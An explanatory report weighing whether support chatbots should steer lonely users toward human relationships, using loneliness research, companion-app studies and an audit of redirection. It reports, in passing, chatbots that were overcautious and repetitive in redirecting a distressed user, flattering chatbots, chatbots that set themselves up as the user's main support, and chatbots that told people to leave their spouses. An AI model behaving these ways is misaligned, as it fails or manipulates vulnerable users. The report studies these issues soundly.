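# Redirecting users toward human relationships as a goal for support chatbots

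## Loneliness, support and the idea of a helper that steps back

Support chatbots are conversational AI systems that people use for comfort, advice or help with distress, whether or not they were built for that. Some are general assistants such as ChatGPT, and others are companion chatbots such as Replika, which its maker sells as a friend or partner. One proposal is that support chatbots should strengthen the user's ties with other people, and step back as those people take over the comfort and advice. In this report, "bridging" means that goal, and "redirecting" means anything a chatbot does to make the user more likely to turn to another person. (Bridging in this sense differs from "bridging social capital", the sociological term for ties across social groups.) The proposal has three main rivals, and a single case can show how all four views differ.

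A man who moved to a new city for work in the spring might tell a chatbot at half past one on a weeknight that he has nobody to talk to.

The chatbot could redirect the user by asking who he last had a proper conversation with. If he mentions his sister, whom he has not phoned since he moved, it could offer to help him write her a message to send in the morning.

The chatbot could instead keep him company by asking how the evening went, responding warmly to what he writes, and mentioning other people only if he does. People who favour this reply think comfort at half past one is worth having for its own sake.

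The chatbot could teach him to handle the thought. "Nobody" is a strong word, so the chatbot asks him to write down the thought and the evidence for and against it, then works out with him what to do at the hour when it usually comes. It lets him decide what to do about his sister.

Or the chatbot could ask the user whether he would like to talk to a person now, and pass him to a volunteer on a support line. The volunteer is a peer supporter, someone without a clinical licence who has often had experiences similar to those of the people they support. An AI system suggests wording to the volunteer, who decides what to send.

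A chatbot can do several of these in one night, but designers disagree about what it should do when they conflict. Suppose he says he would rather not bother his sister and that talking to the chatbot is helping. A designer who puts bridging first wants the chatbot to mention his sister again at some point, perhaps next week. One who thinks chatbot support is good in itself sees no need to. One who puts coping skills first mostly wants him to get through the next bad night without the chatbot. One who would rather equip human supporters wants a person reading his messages by now.

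### What "nobody to talk to" can mean

His sentence could describe several quite different lives, and the useful reply depends on which of them is his.

He may be lonely. Loneliness is the felt gap between the relationships a person has and those they want, while social isolation is having few ties or little contact, however the person feels about it. The two often occur together, but not always. The man might eat lunch with six colleagues every day and play football on Tuesdays, and still be lonely because he would not tell any of those people that his father is ill. A retired woman who lives alone, sees a neighbour on Thursdays and phones an old friend on Sundays is isolated by any count of contacts, but she may have as much company as she wants. Advice to join a club would not address his problem, and she may not need it.

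In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal matters with chatbots for three weeks. Those who used a flattering chatbot ended up less satisfied with their social interactions than those who used a neutral one, but the researchers detected no difference in how much time the two groups spent with others.

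A person's human ties are their lasting relationships with other people, close or casual. Their personal network is all of those ties, including how close they are, how often the people are in contact and what help they give. Perceived support is the person's belief that others would help if needed, and it can be wrong. A man's sister might drive over tonight if he asked, even though he doesn't believe she would. Someone else may rely for years on a friend who turns out to be busy when needed. The belief can also benefit a person even if nobody ever acts on it, since someone who is sure they could call a friend at three in the morning may sleep better.

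So when a user says "I have nobody", a chatbot has to work out whether the people are missing, or the closeness, or the belief. The user may also have people to turn to who are unavailable at that moment. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, point out that people who would prefer a human may turn to AI for this reason, or because they fear judgement or damage to the relationship. Usage patterns fit the first explanation. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), personal use of its chatbot Claude rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and outside the working week the topics move from business correspondence toward emotional support, medical questions and investments.

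Support also needs to be divided into kinds, and Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish four. Emotional support is being cared for and understood, and esteem support is being told that one's view makes sense and that one has strengths. Informational support is advice and fresh ways of seeing the problem, and the fourth kind is certainty about what to do next. They asked 228 people to describe a personal situation and rate how much each kind would matter, coming either from a particular person close to them or from an AI system. Emotional support mattered more from the close person by 0.77 standard deviations, and esteem support by 0.64. The ratings for informational support did not differ significantly. If that is right, the man may not much mind where he gets advice about his lease, but he may care a good deal about who offers him sympathy about his father, which he could still lack even if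 he knows many people who can advise him.

These distinctions matter particularly for bridging because it aims to change a person's social network. An hour of kind conversation with a chatbot might make someone less lonely that night without changing any of their human relationships, and a new friendship might take months to affect how they feel. Researchers measure each of these things with different instruments, and a gain on one does not guarantee a gain on another.

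### Help that withdraws

The idea of a helper who plans to become unnecessary comes from the study of teaching. In *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving* (1976), the psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross described how a tutor helped thirty children, aged three to five, build a pyramid from 21 interlocking wooden blocks. The task was too hard for the children alone. The tutor let each child do as much as possible unaided and stepped in when the child got stuck, first with words and, if those failed, by showing how the pieces fit together. The youngest children needed the tutor to draw them into the task and demonstrate it, while the oldest mostly wanted someone to check their work.

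Wood, Bruner and Ross called this kind of help scaffolding. The tutor handles the parts of a task that are beyond the learner, so that the learner can finish the rest. It works because the tutor watches each attempt, supplies what was missing, and then gives less help if the next attempt goes well or more if it doesn't. They also saw a risk that making the task too comfortable would lead the child to depend on the tutor. Later writers on teaching used the term "fading" for the planned withdrawal of help as the learner takes over.

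This carries over easily to a support chatbot if the user's own skills replace the help. In the first week the chatbot walks the man through the exercise of testing the thought "I have nobody". In the third week it only asks whether he has tried it. By the sixth he does it without opening the app. Because he can do the exercise in the conversation, the chatbot has evidence at each step of how well he is doing, much as the pyramid tutor did, and can go back to giving more help if he struggles.

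The analogy fits bridging less well, because the chatbot is supposed to fade as another person takes over, in this case the sister. Unlike wooden blocks, she has to see the message, have time for it, want to answer and be reasonably good at listening, and the chatbot can't bring about any of that. It normally never talks to her. It can't watch her first attempt and adjust, and it learns how the phone call went only from what he chooses to type afterwards.

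Timing the withdrawal is also harder for a chatbot than for a tutor. If a tutor withdraws help too early, a child drops some blocks and the tutor helps again. If a chatbot withdraws on the assumption that a user's sister will take over, and she doesn't reply, the user has less support than before and another reason to think that nobody cares. A cautious design would therefore withdraw support only after the other person has taken some of it over, and the chatbot would have only second-hand evidence of that.

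Without a plan for stepping back, a helper's role can grow instead. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (Anthropic, 2025), an analysis of conversations with a general assistant, found that people explicitly sought companionship when they faced problems such as persistent loneliness and difficulty forming connections. It also found that longer counselling or coaching conversations occasionally turned into companionship, although the person had not come for that.

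### The forms redirecting can take

Redirecting covers anything from a passing question to an introduction:

- Suggesting a person: the chatbot asks who might be good to talk to about this, and proposes someone the user has mentioned.
- Helping to write a message: the two of them draft the text to the sister, and he sends it.
- Rehearsing a talk: the chatbot plays the sister while he practises telling her about the past few months.
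- Pointing to a group: the chatbot finds a walking club, a bereavement group or an online forum that fits him.
- Introducing two people: a service that knows of two users in similar trouble asks each whether they would like to meet.

Some ways of directing users toward other people require more than others. A chatbot can suggest someone to contact using only the user's own account of his life, but introducing him to a stranger requires the stranger's consent and some confidence that the stranger is safe. Rehearsing a conversation overlaps with skills teaching, since the user may later apply what he practises with the chatbot to conversations with anyone.

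Referring a user to a professional counts as redirecting because it makes the user more likely to turn to another person. Claude already does this often in counselling conversations, according to Anthropic's 2025 analysis. But a course of therapy ends, and whether it leaves the user with stronger human ties depends on what happens outside therapy. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that some people told Claude they used AI because they could not get or afford a professional. In the same study, 22% of people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. Others may have done so without mentioning it.

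### How many people this concerns

Estimates of how many people use chatbots this way vary by a factor of three, mostly because the surveys ask different questions of different groups. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. One in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice, as did one in five of those under 30. In Pew Research Center's (2026) chart of the survey results, the figure for companionship is 4%. Only about half of US adults use chatbots, so one in ten adults is roughly one in five chatbot users.

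Surveys that ask a broader question find higher rates. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* puts the share at 31% of regular users of language models, but that includes asking for help with decisions. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked a representative sample of 2,028 people about companionship, emotional support and social interaction together. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that 33% had used AI for these purposes in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. The weekly and daily figures are probably the most relevant to whether a chatbot should step back, since someone who tried it once has no regular use to reduce.

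Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI went to it for help with their mental health. The share was higher among those in severe psychological distress, at almost half. Gotkine (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice*, puts the figure for adolescents at almost one in five.

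The same use looks small when measured as a share of conversations. Anthropic's 2025 analysis started from about 4.5 million Claude conversations and classed 2.9% as affective, meaning they were driven by an emotional or psychological need. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. The company's 2026 study found that about 6% of conversations sought personal guidance, a broader category that is mostly about health and careers. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, or less than 1% of all conversations. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concern relationships or personal reflection.

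These shares all come from general assistants. Shi and colleagues note that companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai have tens of millions of monthly users, and the proportion there is presumably far higher. But an app's branding is only a rough guide to how people use it. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika and interviewed 30, and found people confiding in ChatGPT and using Replika as a writing assistant.

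Even 2 or 3% of conversations can involve a great many people, partly because each person can have many conversations. If every user had forty chatbot conversations a month, thirty-nine about work and one while in distress, distress would account for only 2.5% of conversations but affect every user. Zhao and colleagues' sample of 625 active ChatGPT users, recruited for a trial of whether AI use replaces contact with people, comes close to this pattern. Relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the conversations collected, yet only a fifth of participants had never used AI for social purposes. The comparison is rough because "social purposes" is a broader category than distress.

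The other reason is volume. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that 1.9% of messages are about relationships or personal reflection, which is roughly 48 million a day. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time of the study behind the 1.9%, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) now puts the number of active users at 1.2 billion. If one in a hundred of them sometimes writes what the man wrote, that is 12 million people.

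## The first view: a support chatbot should lead people to other people

The case for bridging rests on a short argument, and people can get off at any step:

1. People need relationships in which care runs both ways.
2. A chatbot cannot supply these in full.
3. What a chatbot writes affects whether a person turns to others.
4. So a chatbot that aims at the user's good should aim at the user's human ties.

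Some people accept only a mild version of the conclusion. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) recommends that companion chatbots encourage time with friends and family and react positively when the user mentions other relationships. A designer could follow that advice and still expect the user to stay for years. In the stronger version, the chatbot should help the user stop needing it.

### Care that runs both ways

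Much of the support for the claim about two-way care comes from self-determination theory, an account of human motivation by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits* (2000) names three psychological needs: competence (being effective at what one does), autonomy (acting from one's own will) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). Deci and Ryan hold that people are born with these needs and do badly when they go unmet, whether or not they consciously value them. They describe relatedness as the desire "to love and care, and to be loved and cared for", so it includes giving care as well as receiving it. If the man in the new city has kind colleagues but nobody relies on him, his need for relatedness is only partly met.

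There is some evidence that giving support matters, as well as receiving it. *On the benefits of giving as well as receiving autonomy support* (2006) reports two studies of close friends. Autonomy support means, roughly, taking a friend's point of view and backing the choices they make for themselves. In the second study, people who gave more of it rated the friendship more highly, even after the researchers accounted for how much those people received. Giving also predicted well-being more strongly than receiving did. These are correlations, though, and people who already feel well may be more able to give support.

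The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee argues that people need to be needed. Cornelissen's *Being Sure of Each Other* (2021), an edited symposium on Brownlee's book of the same name, includes her example of an older person whose carer changes every week. The care may be good, but the person never gets to show that they can be trusted, or to ask how the carer's daughter is, because they have to start again with each new carer. More care of the same kind would not help, since they lack a chance to matter to someone.

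Brownlee thinks this need is strong enough to ground rights, including a right to some acknowledgement from strangers. The political philosopher Martin O'Neill replies in the symposium that this asks too much. He sympathizes with the Irish villagers who shunned the land agent Captain Boycott in 1880, and he doesn't think they owed Boycott their company. Brownlee answers that Boycott could go home to England, where plenty of people would accept him, whereas a homeless man whom everyone ignores has nowhere else to go. The case for bridging doesn't depend on who is right, because a person can need friends without anyone in particular owing them friendship. Brownlee herself denies that there is a general right to a friend.

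A more damaging doubt is whether everyone has the need to the same degree. The retired woman with two regular contacts a week seems content with very little. Deci and Ryan could reply that this is enough for her, or that she is doing worse than she realises. They hold that needs apply even to people who don't value them, so it is hard to see what she could say that would count against their view. Their own test is to compare how people fare with and without the thing in question, which is reasonable but yields findings about groups. It could establish that most people do worse without close ties, but not whether a particular chatbot user would.

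### What a chatbot leaves out

Valerie Tiberius, a philosopher who studies well-being, says ideal friends are close, enjoy each other's company, do things together, and care about each other for the other's sake. In the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, she concludes that companion chatbots can't be ideal friends because they don't currently care about anyone.

*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) draws on fifty years of research on close relationships. It finds that chatbots can respond in ways that people find supportive but make only superficial requests, so their users miss the benefits of negotiating with a partner and making sacrifices for one. When the man phones his sister, she may want to spend the whole call talking about her own divorce. Listening to her would be a sacrifice and, if the paper is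 right, part of what he would miss with a chatbot.

A developer could try to close the gap by having the chatbot ask users for more. Some users already feel needed. *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction* (Campos-Castillo, Kang and Laestadius, 2026) cites studies of Replika in which users believed that the chatbot had needs they could meet. As far as anyone knows, though, chatbots have no such needs, and pretending that they do gives users a reason to feel guilty about logging off. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which is about teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, advises designers not to let the chatbot imply that the user is responsible for its needs or act distressed when the user leaves. A developer who follows that advice gives up on meeting the need that Brownlee describes.

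Others think reciprocity matters much less. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue that a relationship with an AI is significant because the user perceives that they are in one, and that whether the AI feels anything in return is largely irrelevant. They point out that one-sided relationships between humans also affect people's behaviour and well-being.

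Sahandi and Banks (2026) report figures in *Self-Expansion Through AI* that seem to support this. They reanalysed a survey of 467 adults in the US and UK who used chatbots socially, and sorted them into five groups by how they related to their chatbot. On a seven-point scale of satisfied relatedness, the most detached group averaged 2.67 and the most attached 6.00, and group membership accounted for 34% of the variation. The most attached users gave middling ratings (3.94 out of 7) on whether their chatbot could feel anything, so they evidently didn't need to believe in its feelings to be close to it.

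A defender of bridging can reply that, in the same survey, group membership accounted for only 4% of the variation in loneliness. The most attached users were the least lonely, but there were only about thirty of them, and most of the groups did not differ reliably from one another. The relatedness questions asked how talking to the chatbot affected people's sense of closeness and care, while the loneliness questions asked about the previous two weeks in general. People who feel close to a chatbot will report that talking to it makes them feel close, so some of that 34% probably comes from asking nearly the same thing twice. And a single survey can't show whether attachment eased anyone's loneliness.

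Dolan (2026), in *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine than actual human conversations*, describes a study that gives some support to both sides. In deep conversations, AI created more closeness than human partners did, provided that participants believed they were talking to a person, so a chatbot's words can be good enough. But participants felt less connected when they knew it was a machine, which suggests that people still care who is behind the words.

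The premise is easiest to defend in a modest form. Tiberius grants that many human friendships also fall short of the ideal but are still worth having because they are useful or fun, and that the same can be true of chatbots. A chatbot may well make people feel cared for, but it is much harder to argue that it gives them someone to look after.

### How much influence a chatbot has

Kirk and colleagues cite studies in which people took advice more readily from those they felt emotionally close to. If that carries over to chatbots, one that a user has confided in for months could have a good deal of influence on whether he phones his sister. That influence could also do harm, and Kirk and colleagues mention chatbots that told people to leave their wives. But Manoli and colleagues conclude from their study of heavy users that chatbot use can raise people's confidence and their motivation to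 socialise. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) quotes a Reddit user who realised with a companion chatbot's help that they were transgender, found the confidence to come out to people they knew, and then chose to leave the companion behind.

None of this shows that a chatbot can reliably get people to contact others. The advice studies were about human advisers, and people who post on Reddit about a transformation are not typical users. A chatbot may also change how people feel about their relationships without changing what they do, as seems to have happened with the flattering chatbot in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. Trials in which a chatbot deliberately steers people toward others are a better test.

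Even if the influence is real, a chatbot will be best at sending users to other people once they are attached to it, assuming people listen most to those they feel close to. Preventing that attachment is a large part of bridging's purpose. A less warm chatbot would avoid the attachment, but users might ignore its suggestions.

Defenders of bridging reply that a chatbot also affects users when it says nothing about other people. Kirk and colleagues note that loneliness and poor relationships often come before a strong attachment to an AI, which could start a cycle in which the user relies more on the AI and less on people. A chatbot that keeps the man company every night and never asks about his sister might be reinforcing that cycle.

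Even someone who accepts all three premises could resist the conclusion. People also need sleep, and a chatbot can affect how much they get, but few would make sleep the main goal of a support chatbot. The argument therefore needs a reason to treat human relationships differently. The usual reason is that friends and family provide comfort and advice, so a chatbot that offers the same things is already involved in those relationships. This reason is only as strong as the evidence that chatbots displace human contact. It also leaves open whether a chatbot should steer a person's relationships at all, and people who care most about autonomy object mainly on this point.

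### A design that ends with a message to a friend

Poonsiriwong and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab have proposed an unusually concrete design for bridging. They developed it by asking what happens when people lose a companion chatbot, either because the company changes it or shuts it down or because they decide to leave.

The researchers collected 830,448 posts from five Reddit communities: r/CharacterAI, r/Replika, r/Chatbots, r/MyBoyfriendIsAI and r/AIRelationships. After they removed deleted and empty posts, 307,717 remained. Two of the researchers each coded the same random 500 posts and agreed that one in ten was about losing or leaving a companion. They then used a language model to pick out 86,551 posts from the full set that were likely to be about this, more than four-fifths of them from r/CharacterAI. The researchers read about 800 posts in rounds and stopped after two consecutive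 rounds turned up nothing new.

Users who thought the change could be undone often got stuck trying to undo it. One kept feeding old conversations and letters into a new version of the companion, knowing that she would "glitch, and die again". People who had chosen to leave tended to find it easier to move on, even when it hurt.

The researchers based four design principles on these findings, the psychology of grief, and self-determination theory, and mocked up screens for each principle. They drew the companion as a cloud so that users would expect from the start that it would not last.

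- Closure, not ambiguous loss: the app offers a definite ending and goes over what the user has learned.
- Restoration, not rumination: the app leaves room for mourning the companion, then turns to what comes next, such as a new social skill to work on.
- Practice, not artificial intimacy: a user who is nervous about approaching a new friend at lunch can rehearse it with a fictional character. The screen labels this as roleplay and always shows a way out, and afterwards the user talks over how it went.
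- Relatedness, not dependency: the app directs the user toward other people, so that leaving one companion doesn't just lead to the next.

Three screens show how the principle of relatedness might work. The first reviews what the user did well with other people that month, such as being patient with classmates or starting a difficult conversation. The second suggests getting in touch with a friend they haven't talked to in a while. On the third, the user writes a message to that friend without leaving the app.

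These are design proposals. Poonsiriwong and colleagues did not test whether the screens strengthen users' relationships with other people, or even whether users would send the message.

The Reddit posts don't settle the matter either, because they are mostly about how people react to an ending. People who chose to leave may have done better because they were ready to, in which case inviting others to leave might not help them. One of the closure screens has the companion propose the ending. Some of the distressed posts came from users who believed their chatbot had broken up with them, and this screen could feel much the same. The timing also looks risky, because the app may suggest finishing once the user has reached out to a friend, which could be before the friend has answered.

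Poonsiriwong and colleagues also acknowledge that some people turn to AI companions because they have no accepting family or community. A design that moves them on to other people therefore assumes "destinations that may not exist for all users". The researchers don't want to take away what may be someone's only support, and they leave open whether their approach respects people who simply prefer an AI.

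### Finding people the user does not yet have

Helping the man write to his sister works only because he has one. Campos-Castillo and colleagues, in the medical journal *JMIR AI*, are more concerned with people who have few others to turn to because of where they live or how they are treated. Their examples include Indigenous teenagers in the far north and young transgender people whose families may reject them. The article applies existing sociological theories to chatbots and presents no new data.

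One of these, power-dependence theory, explains dependence by the number of alternatives a person has. Someone who would rather stay home may still go to a concert if their only friend asks. By the same logic, users with fewer other sources of companionship depend more on a chatbot. Campos-Castillo and colleagues suggest that dependence has gone too far when users find it hard to stop using the chatbot even though it harms them. They propose giving users more alternatives by teaching them how to make friends and referring them to local groups.

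This gives designers a reason for bridging that doesn't require any view about what is special in human care. For the same reason, it doesn't show that the alternatives should be people. If only the number of alternatives counts, a second chatbot would do as well as a walking club. The argument about two-way care is still needed to explain why designers should favor people.

Another of the theories, resource substitution, holds that people with few resources benefit more from each one. An isolated user might therefore gain the most from a chatbot's company but also be the most likely to become dependent on it. Campos-Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether isolated groups do benefit more.

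Campos-Castillo and colleagues also want chatbots to address the conditions that leave people isolated. Most health chatbot programmes focus on the individual, with advice on sleep or exercise. They would add referrals to a recreation league, a therapist or a housing service, and help with contacting a local politician or joining a campaign. In the symposium on Brownlee's book, O'Neill made the related point that long or unstable working hours make it hard for people to plan time with friends and family. If the man works late most evenings, help with writing to his sister won't give him time to see her. But a chatbot can't shorten his hours, and it can only refer him to groups that exist. Some of these referrals would also bring him services rather than relationships, since a housing adviser may solve his problem and never speak to him again.

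### Why coping skills look too narrow

People who hold this view rarely object to teaching coping skills, but they think it is too small a goal. In Deci and Ryan's terms, a technique for handling bad thoughts mainly serves the need for competence, while psychological health requires that all three needs be met. Suppose the man becomes very good at examining the thought that he has nobody. If the thought is false, the exercise may show him that, and he may phone his sister. If he really has nobody to tell about his father's illness, an honest look at the evidence will confirm it. He may be calmer afterwards, which is worth something, but he will still have nobody to tell, and nobody will confide in him either.

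Some also worry that coping makes it easier to put up with isolation. Deci and Ryan observe that hungry people look harder for food, whereas people whose psychological needs go unmet often stop pursuing them and settle for substitutes, which can leave the need unmet for longer. Someone who has learned to get through the nights might feel less pressure to change anything else. This is conjecture, since Deci and Ryan were not writing about coping exercises, and someone who copes better might instead find it easier to go out and meet people.

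In practice the two goals overlap, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues made practising social skills one of their four principles. The goals differ in what counts as success. A coping programme succeeds if the man can get through a bad night without the app. Someone who puts bridging first would also ask, six months later, whether he has anyone to call.

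## The second view: chatbot support is good in itself, and redirecting can hurt

People who hold the second view care more about how the man gets through tonight than about whom he can call in six months. His sister is asleep. She might be kind if he woke her once, but probably not if he did it every week. The chatbot answers at once and won't gossip about him, and he can bring it the same worry repeatedly without wearing anyone out.

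Users give similar reasons. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey of students and the general public, most people in both groups ranked constant availability and accessibility as their top reasons. For *It happened to be the perfect thing*, Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people in eight countries who used chatbots for their mental health. Most described the chatbots as patient, kind and non-judgmental, and as expecting nothing in return. One woman said a chatbot felt safer than friends or therapists.

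Many users also have nobody suitable to ask. One man told Siddals and colleagues that therapists were scarce and too expensive where he lived in China. A woman deciding whether to stay in touch with her parents said she had nobody to discuss it with. Telling users to talk to their family is bad advice if the family is unsafe. According to Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that an AI companion can be better company than a lot of humans are, and wants people to think about the possible benefits for the lonely before they reject the idea.

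### What fifteen minutes with a chatbot does

The best evidence that a chatbot's company makes people feel less lonely comes from the experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In the first, people recruited online rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after spending fifteen minutes on one of five activities.

| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
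|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with a chatbot they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by about seven points both among people who talked to the chatbot and among those who talked to a person. The drop among people who watched YouTube was not statistically significant, and people who did nothing became lonelier. People also felt less lonely after using the chatbot than they had predicted, so some who would benefit may never try one.

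The comparison with human company is less rigorous than it appears. De Freitas and colleagues recruited 601 people and excluded about half for failing comprehension checks, mostly because of one confusing question, though the results were similar when they included those people. They also moved anyone who couldn't be paired with a human partner within a minute to the disguised chatbot, so assignment to those two groups was not fully random. And with about fifty people in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate difference between the chatbot and the human partner.

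In one of their later, larger experiments, 1,381 people talked for fifteen minutes to one of three chatbots built on GPT-4. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, and an assistant told to stay formal and unemotional reduced it by 2.1. A third chatbot, which could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion, made no significant difference. People rated how heard they felt at an average of 71 out of 100 with the companion, 25 with the assistant and 12 with the limited chatbot. Feeling heard statistically accounted for more of the companion's advantage than how well people thought the chatbot performed. But the researchers changed the chatbot's whole manner at once, so they can't be sure that feeling heard caused the advantage.

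De Freitas and colleagues also ran a version of the study with 713 people that asked about loneliness only afterwards, because asking beforehand might have revealed the study's purpose. Those who had talked to the companion had an average loneliness score of 25.6, compared with 36.9 for those who had talked to the limited chatbot. The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), adds that distraction and talking about oneself do not explain the benefit on their own.

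A warm chatbot can probably make people feel less lonely right after they talk to it. A single session can't show how they feel the next morning or whether they are more likely to call someone. The participants were also paid volunteers from the general population, and presumably few were in distress in the middle of the night. The human partner was a stranger, and an old friend might have done better but might not have been available.

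A week-long study by De Freitas and colleagues offers some evidence on whether the relief lasts until the next morning. They asked one group to talk to a chatbot for fifteen minutes a day, and another only to report their loneliness. Among the 314 people who completed all seven days with the chatbot, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it. But the 362 people who never used the chatbot scored 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. Chatbot users therefore don't seem to have started their daily sessions any less lonely than people who had no chatbot. De Freitas's later paper, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), describes the relief as "acute rather than durable" and says it did not accumulate across sessions. In a two-week student trial described in UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing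 loneliness*, a chatbot eased bad moods but not loneliness.

### Supplement or replacement

If the relief has to be renewed every day, the rest of the person's life matters. Manoli and colleagues asked about this when they interviewed 15 Replika users and 15 ChatGPT users, all of whom used their chatbot for more than three hours a week.

All but one of the Replika users named something the chatbot gave them that people often could not. A woman whose disability made it hard to leave home valued its stability, because it was "probably not going to reject" her. A divorced man who thought he was mildly autistic liked not having to put on a social mask. A manager asked ChatGPT questions when he was too embarrassed to admit at work that he didn't know something. Another user pointed out that nobody could put up with someone asking "But why?" for twelve hours a day. A 23-year-old who felt isolated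 after moving to a new city used ChatGPT like a counsellor.

Most of them saw the chatbot as a supplement. Nearly all the Replika users said they would still prefer human relationships when circumstances allowed, and one called her Replika "more like a complement than a competition". The woman with the disability had made a plan with her chatbot to leave the house more, which included texting it if she needed help while out. Her case fits the second view, in which company makes it easier to face other people without the chatbot pushing anyone toward them.

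The divorced man is a harder case. He told Manoli and colleagues that he had "stopped looking for human dates" as soon as he met his Replika, because she gave him all he needed without the baggage. He already thought romance was unrealistic while he was raising a child. Someone who puts bridging first will think he is giving up on a relationship he might have found. On the second view, he has made a reasonable choice about his own life, and a chatbot that kept suggesting he date again would be a nuisance.

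These are people's own accounts, and someone can sincerely call a chatbot a supplement while seeing friends less than before. People who had tried a chatbot and disliked it wouldn't have been in the study. Even so, about a third of those interviewed reported bad effects, including shame about the relationship, and one man expected his family to think he was crazy if they found out. Some users in other research describe the harm that bridging is meant to prevent. One user in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) says that depending on chatbots for emotional support is "hindering my ability to seek help from friends, family, or professionals".

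### When redirecting feels like rejection

The second view also holds that redirecting can do harm. Most of the people Siddals and colleagues interviewed had run into safety measures that interrupted a conversation, such as scripted warnings about the limits of AI or advice to see a professional. Some found this awkward, while others felt rejected at a time of need. An 18-year-old said that when you show strong emotion and the chatbot turns you away, "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people". An American man had started censoring himself to avoid setting off the warnings, so the chatbot would have less information about his state the next time he was in trouble.

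Anna, a 24-year-old in the Czech Republic, told a chatbot she was depressed, and it told her to speak to a professional. She answered that she had already called the local crisis line and it hadn't helped, which was why she was writing. The chatbot repeated that it was only an AI and not as good as a person, and she had to argue with it to get any sympathy.

The problem there may have been the repetition more than the suggestion. The chatbot could have asked Anna what had happened on the call. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) found in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* that chatbots hardly ever ask this sort of question. They ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, in which a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help. Every chatbot suggested help at first. After that, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept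 recommending it through an average of 9.94 refusals out of ten, while Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first. The chatbots urged the user to seek help in 8,818 replies, but asked what was keeping the user from seeking it in only 173 of them.

The simulated users couldn't feel rejected, so the audit can't show which behaviour is kinder or safer. But it gives some reason to think that people like Anna are objecting to redirecting done badly. It also raises a problem for the second view, because the chatbots that stopped suggesting outside help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Nepal and colleagues note that this goes against suicide-prevention training for laypeople, which teaches them to connect the person to help and avoid becoming the main support. Someone can think chatbot company is good in itself and still want the chatbot to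 bring up other help when a life may be at risk.

Some people also welcome the suggestion. One of Siddals and colleagues' interviewees said her chatbot, Pi, encouraged her to talk to her therapist when things got too dark, and she didn't mind at all. She was already seeing a therapist, and Pi kept talking to her.

### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Linnea Laestadius, who studies public health, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, have made a similar case against reminding users that chatbots aren't human. New York requires companion chatbots to disclose this and to repeat it at least once every three hours, according to Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*. California has a narrower law that focuses on minors. Lawmakers hope the reminders will make users less dependent on chatbots.

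University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises an opinion paper in which Laestadius and Campos-Castillo doubt that such reminders help. Several studies have found that people become attached to chatbots even though they know the chatbots aren't human. A reminder might even strengthen the attachment, because people often confide in a chatbot precisely because it isn't human and so won't judge or tease them, and confiding tends to make people feel closer. If the chatbot is the only thing that makes someone feel less alone, being told again that it isn't a person may also make them feel more alone. The researchers fear that, in the most extreme case, a user might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot, and they point to a young person whose final message expressed that wish.

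The argument that reminders are useless is weaker than the argument that they can hurt. People can know something and still react to hearing it at a particular moment. In the study of deep conversations that Dolan described, participants felt less close to a partner they knew was a machine. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo leave the question open and want researchers to find out how to word reminders and when to pause them.

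Only part of this applies to a question such as "have you talked to a friend about this?" A reminder tells users something they already know and can do nothing about, but the question might help, since the man may not have thought of his sister, or may have assumed she wouldn't want to hear from him. There is also no obvious reason the question would make him confide more in the chatbot.

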